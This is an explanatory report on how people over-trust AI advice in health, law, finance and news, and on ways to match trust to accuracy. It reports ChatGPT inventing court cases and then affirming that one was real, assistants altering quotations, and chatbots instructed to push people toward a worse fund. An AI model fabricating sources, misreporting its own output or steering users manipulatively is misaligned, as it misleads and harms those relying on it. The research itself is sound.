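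To calculate those percentages, the researchers had to find the cancers that screening had missed, so they followed the women and counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. This follow-up addresses the main weakness of a personal tally, which is that the user never hears about many of the errors. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain that difference. The evidence that AI finds more cancers at screening is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves fewer to appear later.

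The track record is for radiologists using particular software on one type of image. It is not evidence that a chat assistant will accurately answer a question about a lump, even though people call both AI. The assistant does a different task, usually without a radiologist, and nobody follows its users for two years to find out what it missed.

### Legal advice and invented cases

Laypeople may be more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from lawyers when they don't know the source. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders and colleagues, 2024) reports this result from the first two of three experiments with 288 people. In the third, participants could tell the two sources apart better than chance, though far from perfectly.

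The preference could come from the style of the advice or its content. Schneiders and colleagues let the lawyers and the model write as they normally would, so the advice differed in length and complexity as well as content. They suggest that vocabulary and sentence structure may make a model sound more certain than it should, and that clients could then act on invented facts stated decisively. The experiments measured willingness to act on advice about someone else's problem, so they can't show how often real clients follow an assistant's advice or end up worse off for it.

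A well-known American case shows that lawyers can fail to notice when AI invents court decisions. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had filed it too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find earlier decisions that would help, and in March 2023 a colleague filed a brief that relied on them. Avianca's lawyers could not find several of the decisions because they did not exist.

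Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that the others were in standard legal databases. When Judge Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed texts that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the false opinions. He penalized them largely for standing by the decisions after the court had questioned them, and wrote that there was nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

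Castel also examined the text of *Varghese* and called its legal analysis gibberish. The text had names, a docket number and quotations, as a real decision would. That was enough to convince a lawyer who was not looking for a forgery, but not a judge who read the reasoning. Schwartz said he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. His check failed because he asked the system that had made the error, when a search for the case in a legal database would have taken minutes.

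Many courts have since dealt with similar filings, and Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of the decisions. It shows that the problem recurs and what penalties courts impose, but it does not give an error rate. Calculating one would require the total number of filings that lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, including those with only genuine citations, and nobody records that. If people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents one year and 1% contain invented cases, and the next year they file 100,000 and 0.3% do, the number of bad filings rises from 100 to 300. Yet the tools, or the people using them, make this error less than a third as often.

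The number of filings is probably rising. Shah and Levy (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, document that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people who represent themselves in American federal civil courts. The database also omits errors that the courts don't notice. An opponent who looks up an invented case soon finds that it doesn't exist, but a wrong description of a real case takes longer to spot. A falling count could therefore mean only that assistants were inventing fewer cases and misdescribing more real ones.

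### Financial advice

Some errors in financial advice can go unnoticed because the investor's portfolio still grows. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which most of the language models tested recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility and could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years. However, the professionals' fees used up much of their advantage, so they were not clearly the better choice.

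People may also follow financial advice that they could have checked by arithmetic. University of Bayreuth (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose an investment provider and earned more for better choices. One provider was always cheaper, whatever amount a participant invested. Some participants chose alone, while others had advice from an AI chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human adviser. The researchers made this advice either correct or biased. Correct AI advice helped participants substantially, but biased AI advice could steer them strongly towards the wrong choice.

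Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) appears to describe the same research, so the two accounts should probably count as one piece of evidence. In the study it describes, 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest made no difference. Because the chatbot was instructed to mislead, these results do not show how often a general-purpose assistant would recommend the worse of two funds.

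An adviser's manner can matter more to users than the quality of the advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi and colleagues had 64 people use language models as investment advisers in a laboratory. The models often matched human advisers at finding out what a client wanted, but had trouble when the client's wishes conflicted. Participants seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. They were more satisfied with an extroverted adviser, and felt more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches the experiments on conversational health advice.

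Human involvement can also make advice more appealing. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank that gave customers investment advice either from AI alone or from AI and a human adviser together. Customers were more likely to follow the joint advice. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the emotional appeal of the adviser's involvement, rather than to a belief that people and AI produce better advice together. Following the advice more closely left these customers better off, but the adviser's involvement would have made them follow bad advice more closely too.

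Investors eventually see results, but these are noisy feedback on the advice. In three experiments with 1,176 people, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) compared recommendations from ChatGPT with those from a financial professional. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. This preference weakened when people saw interim investment results, which the paper attributes to outcomes distracting them from the quality of the recommendation.

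Suppose one adviser's portfolio beats another's in 55% of years. Over five years, the better adviser has a 59% chance of winning most of them. An investor would need to watch for about 270 years to have a 95% chance of seeing the better adviser come out ahead. An investor who judges advice by returns may therefore never have a useful record, but can immediately check costs, fees and whether two funds hold the same assets.

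### News

News organisations have tested assistants by asking them about current events and having journalists mark the replies. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) summarises a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of the answers from leading chatbots contained significant errors. About a fifth introduced factual mistakes such as wrong dates or numbers. The assistants also altered or invented around one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

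In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. They found serious sourcing problems, such as a cited article that did not support the claim, in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

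The 20% figure is closer than the 45% figure to a rate of factual error. The other problems still matter, because a wrong or missing source makes an answer harder to check. The 20% applies only to the questions the broadcasters chose and to the assistants as they were in mid-2025. The journalists also knew they were looking for faults, and auditing ordinary news articles the same way would have provided a useful comparison.

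Audits of this kind don't involve readers, so evidence of what people do has to come from other surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of American adults got news from chatbots. BBC research released alongside the 2025 audit found that just over a third of British adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. It is impossible to say whether a third is too many without knowing which summaries these people had read and whether they had opened the original articles.

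### What people say about trust and what they do

Many people who use AI for advice do not rate it as very accurate. In another survey, Pew questioned 5,111 American adults in October 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports that 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, while 85% got it from doctors and other providers. According to Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated the chatbots extremely or very accurate, but nearly half called them very convenient.

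In the June 2026 survey, by contrast, 47% of people who used chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful. The surveys defined users differently, but both sets of answers could be sincere, because a reply can help someone understand a laboratory result or think of questions for a doctor without being reliable enough to act on. People run a risk if they use a source because it is convenient, doubt its accuracy, and don't check it.

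Trusting AI is compatible with knowing that it makes mistakes, since an adviser can be fallible and still be right most of the time. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. Investment Week's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media* (2026) reports that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers, while 73% knew that AI could give inaccurate information. At least 29% must therefore have both trusted AI tools and known that they could be wrong (56 + 73 − 100). But knowing that an assistant sometimes errs does not help people find its wrong answers, just as Ana's 80% did not help her find them.

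People may follow an AI's advice more closely than a human's, yet still prefer a human adviser. This happened in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, where most participants who could choose their adviser picked the financial professional over ChatGPT. The paper suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see a recommendation. Letting the recommendation settle their doubts is reasonable if they can judge its quality, for example by noticing that it spreads the money across many companies. If they can't, a well-written reply may reassure them without giving them any evidence that it is right.

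People's stated trust in moral advice also differs from their reliance on it. Landes and colleagues (2026) found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy but were just as ready to revise their judgments after advice from a language model. In a further experiment, the model defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. The researchers conclude that people decide whether to defer by judging each response on its own, not by considering past performance. If so, a reply only has to seem good enough, and a fluent assistant's replies nearly always will.

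Self-reports of behaviour can also mislead. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later said they had followed its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships, but nobody observed whether they had. In the Chinese hospital experiment, patients with access to the chatbot said they were less likely to comply with their doctor's advice, although hospital records showed no material change in whether they kept appointments, bought the medicines or completed the tests. The survey sample was much smaller than the set of records, which may account for part of the difference.

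Users' reports of how often they check AI output may also be unreliable. In the survey of 187 users by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verified what a language model told them, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. But some of those who said they always verified also admitted to relying on summaries without question, perhaps because they didn't think of a summary as something to verify. Ryser and colleagues also cite an international study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it and over half reported mistakes at work as a result.

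One respondent described a more detailed policy and was more likely to check an answer if a mistake would have a greater impact, if they knew too little to judge it, or if it seemed illogical. The first two conditions closely match the rule for when to check. Under them, the grapefruit patient would ask a pharmacist even though both replies sounded logical. A user who checked only answers that seemed illogical would have acted on whichever reply came first.

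## Trials of ways to bring trust into line with accuracy

A remedy for misplaced trust should make people reject more wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a user accepts 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If a warning makes the user reject one in ten of the answers they would have accepted, right and wrong alike, then over 100 replies the user avoids 0.8 wrong answers and loses 8.1 right ones. A remedy should also take little time, because people who have to spend two minutes checking every reply may stop checking or stop using the assistant.

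### Explanations, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links to sources, and also looked at contradictions within an answer. 308 American adults each answered eight two-option questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Before answering each question, they saw a reply from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

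| What came with the answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 64 seconds |
| Links | 73% | 32% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% | 82 seconds |

Explanations alone made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. That gain on right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects is statistically significant.

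When an explanation included links, people took about 18 seconds longer per question and answered about four more in every 100 correctly. That is roughly eight minutes for each extra correct answer, which is worth the time for a question about medicines but not for a pub quiz.

Removing explanations would be a mistake with an accurate assistant. If people behaved the same way however accurate the AI was, links alone would be the best format for an AI that was right less than 57% of the time. Above that, an explanation with links would be better. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get 74% of the questions right with an explanation and links, 72% with an explanation alone and 69% with links alone.

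Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When links were available, participants clicked at least one 26% of the time. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who didn't. As with the optional verification button, people chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't.

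The links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong and most of those answers were wrong too. The links were all real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links could make a false answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone correct it.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, while none of the right ones did. One gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two thirds, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes the share about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. The contradictions occurred naturally and in only three questions, so something else about those questions might explain the difference.

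Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This looks promising because the software would rarely highlight a right answer. But even software that found every contradiction would have flagged only a quarter of the wrong explanations in this experiment.

### Who checks when checking is easy

Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions each, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. For each question, a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 showed them its answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. To check it, they were free to ask the chatbot more, press a button that opened a Google search, or go anywhere else on the web. A browser extension recorded the address of every page they opened.

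The chatbot was neutral for about half of the participants and warm for the rest, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" The researchers had a model rewrite the neutral answers to be warm, so that only the manner would differ.

Checking was mostly a habit. Of 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages (not chatbots or AI search summaries) on all six questions, 54 did so on some, and 63 never did. People were not detectably more or less likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Afterwards, 115 people said they had checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. The records suggest that fewer were so selective, although for some people the conditions may have applied to every question or to none.

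People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open web pages or consult another AI, and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The lawyer Steven Schwartz mistakenly relied on the same chatbot when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real. The chatbot in the study always linked to its sources, but these made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that people opened.

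Suspicion of the chatbot went with more correct answers when it was wrong and fewer when it was right. Participants rated how difficult each question was for the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about two and a half times the odds that the participant answered correctly. When it was right, the same difference was associated with odds about 80% lower. General trust in chatbots showed the opposite pattern.

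Knowledge of chatbots looks more useful. People who said they understood terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong and not detectably worse when it was right. However, they agreed with its wrong answers about as often as others did, so it is unclear how their knowledge helped. Teaching people the terms might not have the same effect.

### What warmth changed

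Warmth did not detectably change how often people checked or how many questions they got right, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer, compared with the neutral chatbot. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth nudges people towards the chatbot's answer when they are uncertain.

The evidence that warmth matters specifically for wrong answers is weak. The odds of agreeing with a right answer were also nearly twice as high with the warm chatbot, though this result was just short of statistical significance. The similar estimates suggest that warmth made people a little more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong, but chance could explain the effect across all answers combined. The chatbots also differed only modestly in perceived warmth, with participants rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one 5.7. A company could make its assistant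 less warm without taking up users' time, but this experiment doesn't show how many errors that would prevent.

### Why another AI predicted accuracy and web search did not

Participants who consulted other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, got more questions right, but those who opened more ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest this is because an AI tool can compare many pages at once, whereas their participants often settled for one source that agreed with the chatbot.

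The questions probably contributed to this result, because the researchers had chosen ones on which web pages conflict and had taken the wrong options from misleading search results. For example, when the chatbot wrongly named Venezuela instead of Colombia as second in plant biodiversity, a participant who checked Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries would have found Venezuela ahead. Web search might do much better on a question that reliable pages answer consistently, such as whether simvastatin interacts with grapefruit.

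Consulting another AI was correlated with higher accuracy, but a further analysis gives reason to doubt that the second AI caused the gain. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but on questions where a person used more of them than usual, that person was no more accurate than usual. If the second AI had been supplying correct answers, accuracy should have risen on those questions. Perhaps people who consult several AI tools are also better at judging answers, or perhaps they turned to a second AI mainly on hard questions, which would hide a real benefit.

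The advantage also appeared only when the first chatbot was right, so the second AI may have stopped people from rejecting right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones. This would be expected if the second system often makes the same mistakes as the first.

The extension recorded addresses but not what people read, so the researchers could not tell which answers the other sources gave. It also deterred most people invited to take part, and those willing to install it may not be typical.

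### Making people think first

An older approach tries to change how people consider advice. It uses cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make a person reason about it. The idea came from medicine and aviation, which used methods such as checklists and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Software might ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's.

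*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, found that such steps reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did. People tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The steps were most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, such people were already harder for an AI to persuade, so the steps may be least useful to the people who are more easily persuaded and need them most.

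Less overreliance does not guarantee better choices. In the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, making a prediction first did not help people choose when to follow the AI.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the method to AI-assisted writing, in which people review a plan the AI proposes. It warns that too much interruption can add mental effort, reduce performance or lower trust. The compulsory verification button in Liao and Sundar's experiment is a similar device, though they tested it only on false answers.

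A forced step seems best suited to questions people already know something about. The grapefruit patient could have thought about the first reply for a minute and still not known whether it was true.

### Disclaimers, accuracy figures and practice

A general disclaimer appears on right and wrong answers alike, so its likelihood ratio is 1. It can inform someone who thinks AI is never wrong, but many people already know that AI makes mistakes. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment did not lower trust. Kim and colleagues mention disclaimers as an option when an AI is consistently inaccurate, but did not test them.

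Accuracy figures can do more to match trust to accuracy if they are given separately for each type of question, as in the earlier example of routine and unusual questions. But people may not make full use of such figures. In the lie-detection experiment, participants followed an accurate detector only slightly more closely than a poor one.

Practice with feedback has worked better. Shaw and Nave paid some participants and told them their results, and these participants were better than others at telling right advice from wrong. Participants in the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues soon corrected most of their misjudgement of an AI's ability.

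Practice is harder to design for an accurate assistant. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, a session of 20 typical questions contains only two errors on average and has a 12% chance of containing none. A trainer can add more errors so that people learn what they look like, but people may then expect errors too often, so the trainer should also tell them the real error rate.

### What developers want their assistants to do

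The experiments with matched wording suggest that assistants could help by sounding unsure only when they are likely to be wrong. Two leading developers have asked for something similar in published documents.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its model, Claude, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which they say plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic wants Claude to hold high standards of honesty. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists "calibrated" among the honesty traits the constitution describes. A calibrated assistant would avoid both unnecessary hedges and false certainty.

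OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, the ways to reduce harm from an assistant's errors include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a patient's remark that grapefruit juice must be safe in the morning.

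Product changes can make this kind of honesty easier or harder. In March 2026, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". The update helped users if the caveats it removed were mostly from right answers, because expressed confidence then became a better guide to accuracy. Removing caveats from wrong answers would have hidden errors.

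OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a formal framework. OpenAI describes it as a target that its models do not yet follow perfectly, so the document is not evidence of how they behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely the models follow it by giving them 596 short test conversations. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the tested models, graded all the replies, including its own. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

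These rates cover everything from tone to safety, so they do not show how often a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often users make such requests. The tests also predate the August section on capabilities and limits. The guessing rates from Artificial Analysis are closer to what a user needs to know.

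### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law directly addresses overreliance on AI, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such a system must be supplied to the organisation using it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its abilities and limits. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the law calls automation bias. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the text specifically mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions.

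The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops or supplies the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus neglects how a system's design and the setting in which people use it can cause overreliance. It also argues that a duty to make people aware would be hard to enforce. The evidence on disclaimers suggests that awareness may not prevent overreliance anyway, since people can know that an assistant makes mistakes and still accept most of them.

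The EU has postponed the rule, which was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a regulation published in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and education. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date. For AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

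Cooley also gives a date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The original Act already had a 2030 deadline for authorities' older systems, so an agency buying a new system should check whether the 2030 date applies to it.

The same regulation weakened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now, according to Cooley, the Commission and member states have to support companies' efforts to teach their staff.

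### A benefits-advice service

A charity in an EU country might have advisers who use an AI assistant to answer 1,000 questions a month about welfare benefits. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act treats systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules to a charity's advisers would probably fall outside that category, so Article 14 would not apply. The charity still has good reason to measure overreliance, because a client who misses a deadline may lose months of income.

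For each question, the charity should record:

- the type of question, without details that identify the client
- the version of the model and the date of the benefit rules
- the assistant's answer, and whether the adviser accepted it
- the time the adviser spent

A specialist then marks a random sample of the assistant's answers without knowing what the adviser decided. The sample must include answers that advisers accepted without question, because that is where unnoticed errors will be. Suppose the specialist marks 50 answers of each type and finds 49 right on forms, 43 on eligibility and amounts, and 40 on appeal deadlines. The error rates in the table below come from applying the earlier rule for updating on a tally to these results.

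The charity can then compare three policies: letting advisers accept the answer, having them check it, and having the assistant decline to answer and pass the question to a specialist. Suppose a check costs €5 and catches 70% of errors, but also makes advisers reject 5% of right answers. When advisers reject an answer, the question goes to a specialist, who costs €30 and is always right. The table gives the expected cost per question, including harm to clients.

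| Type of question | Estimated error rate | Cost of an error | Accept | Check | Decline and refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which form to use | 4% | €40 | **€1.50** | €7.70 | €30 |
| Eligibility and amounts | 15% | €300 | €46 | **€23** | €30 |
| Appeal deadlines | 21% | €2,000 | €423 | €138 | **€30** |

Advisers should check the assistant's answers about eligibility. They should accept its answers about forms, except for a random few that they check to add to the track record. The assistant should decline to answer questions about appeal deadlines, questions of a type that nobody has tested, and questions that depend on rules that have changed since the last sample. If a client has left out a fact that matters, such as a partner's income, the assistant should ask for it before answering.

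The weakest assumption is that checks catch 70% of errors, so the charity should measure it. Suppose a specialist marks 200 more eligibility answers that advisers have checked:

| | Adviser accepted | Adviser rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 162 | 8 |
| Assistant wrong | 18 | 12 |

The underreliance rate is 8 out of 170, or about 5%, as assumed. The overreliance rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%, so checks catch only 40% of errors. At that rate, the expected cost of checking is about €36 per question, so the charity should send eligibility questions to specialists for now. A single figure for how often advisers agreed with the right answer would have looked reassuring, because the assistant is usually right.

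The charity could then test a remedy, such as linking each answer to the exact paragraph of the rules. If links raised the share of errors caught to 60% and changed nothing else, checking would cost €27.50 per question and again be cheaper than referral. A trial could show links on a random half of eligibility questions, with specialists reviewing every answer before it reached a client.

Such a trial is slow because wrong answers are scarce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, the charity would need about 95 wrong answers in each half. At an error rate of 15%, that means about 1,250 eligibility questions, or four months' worth if the charity gets 300 a month. If the supplier replaced the model halfway through, the charity would have to analyse the two periods separately and might need to start again.
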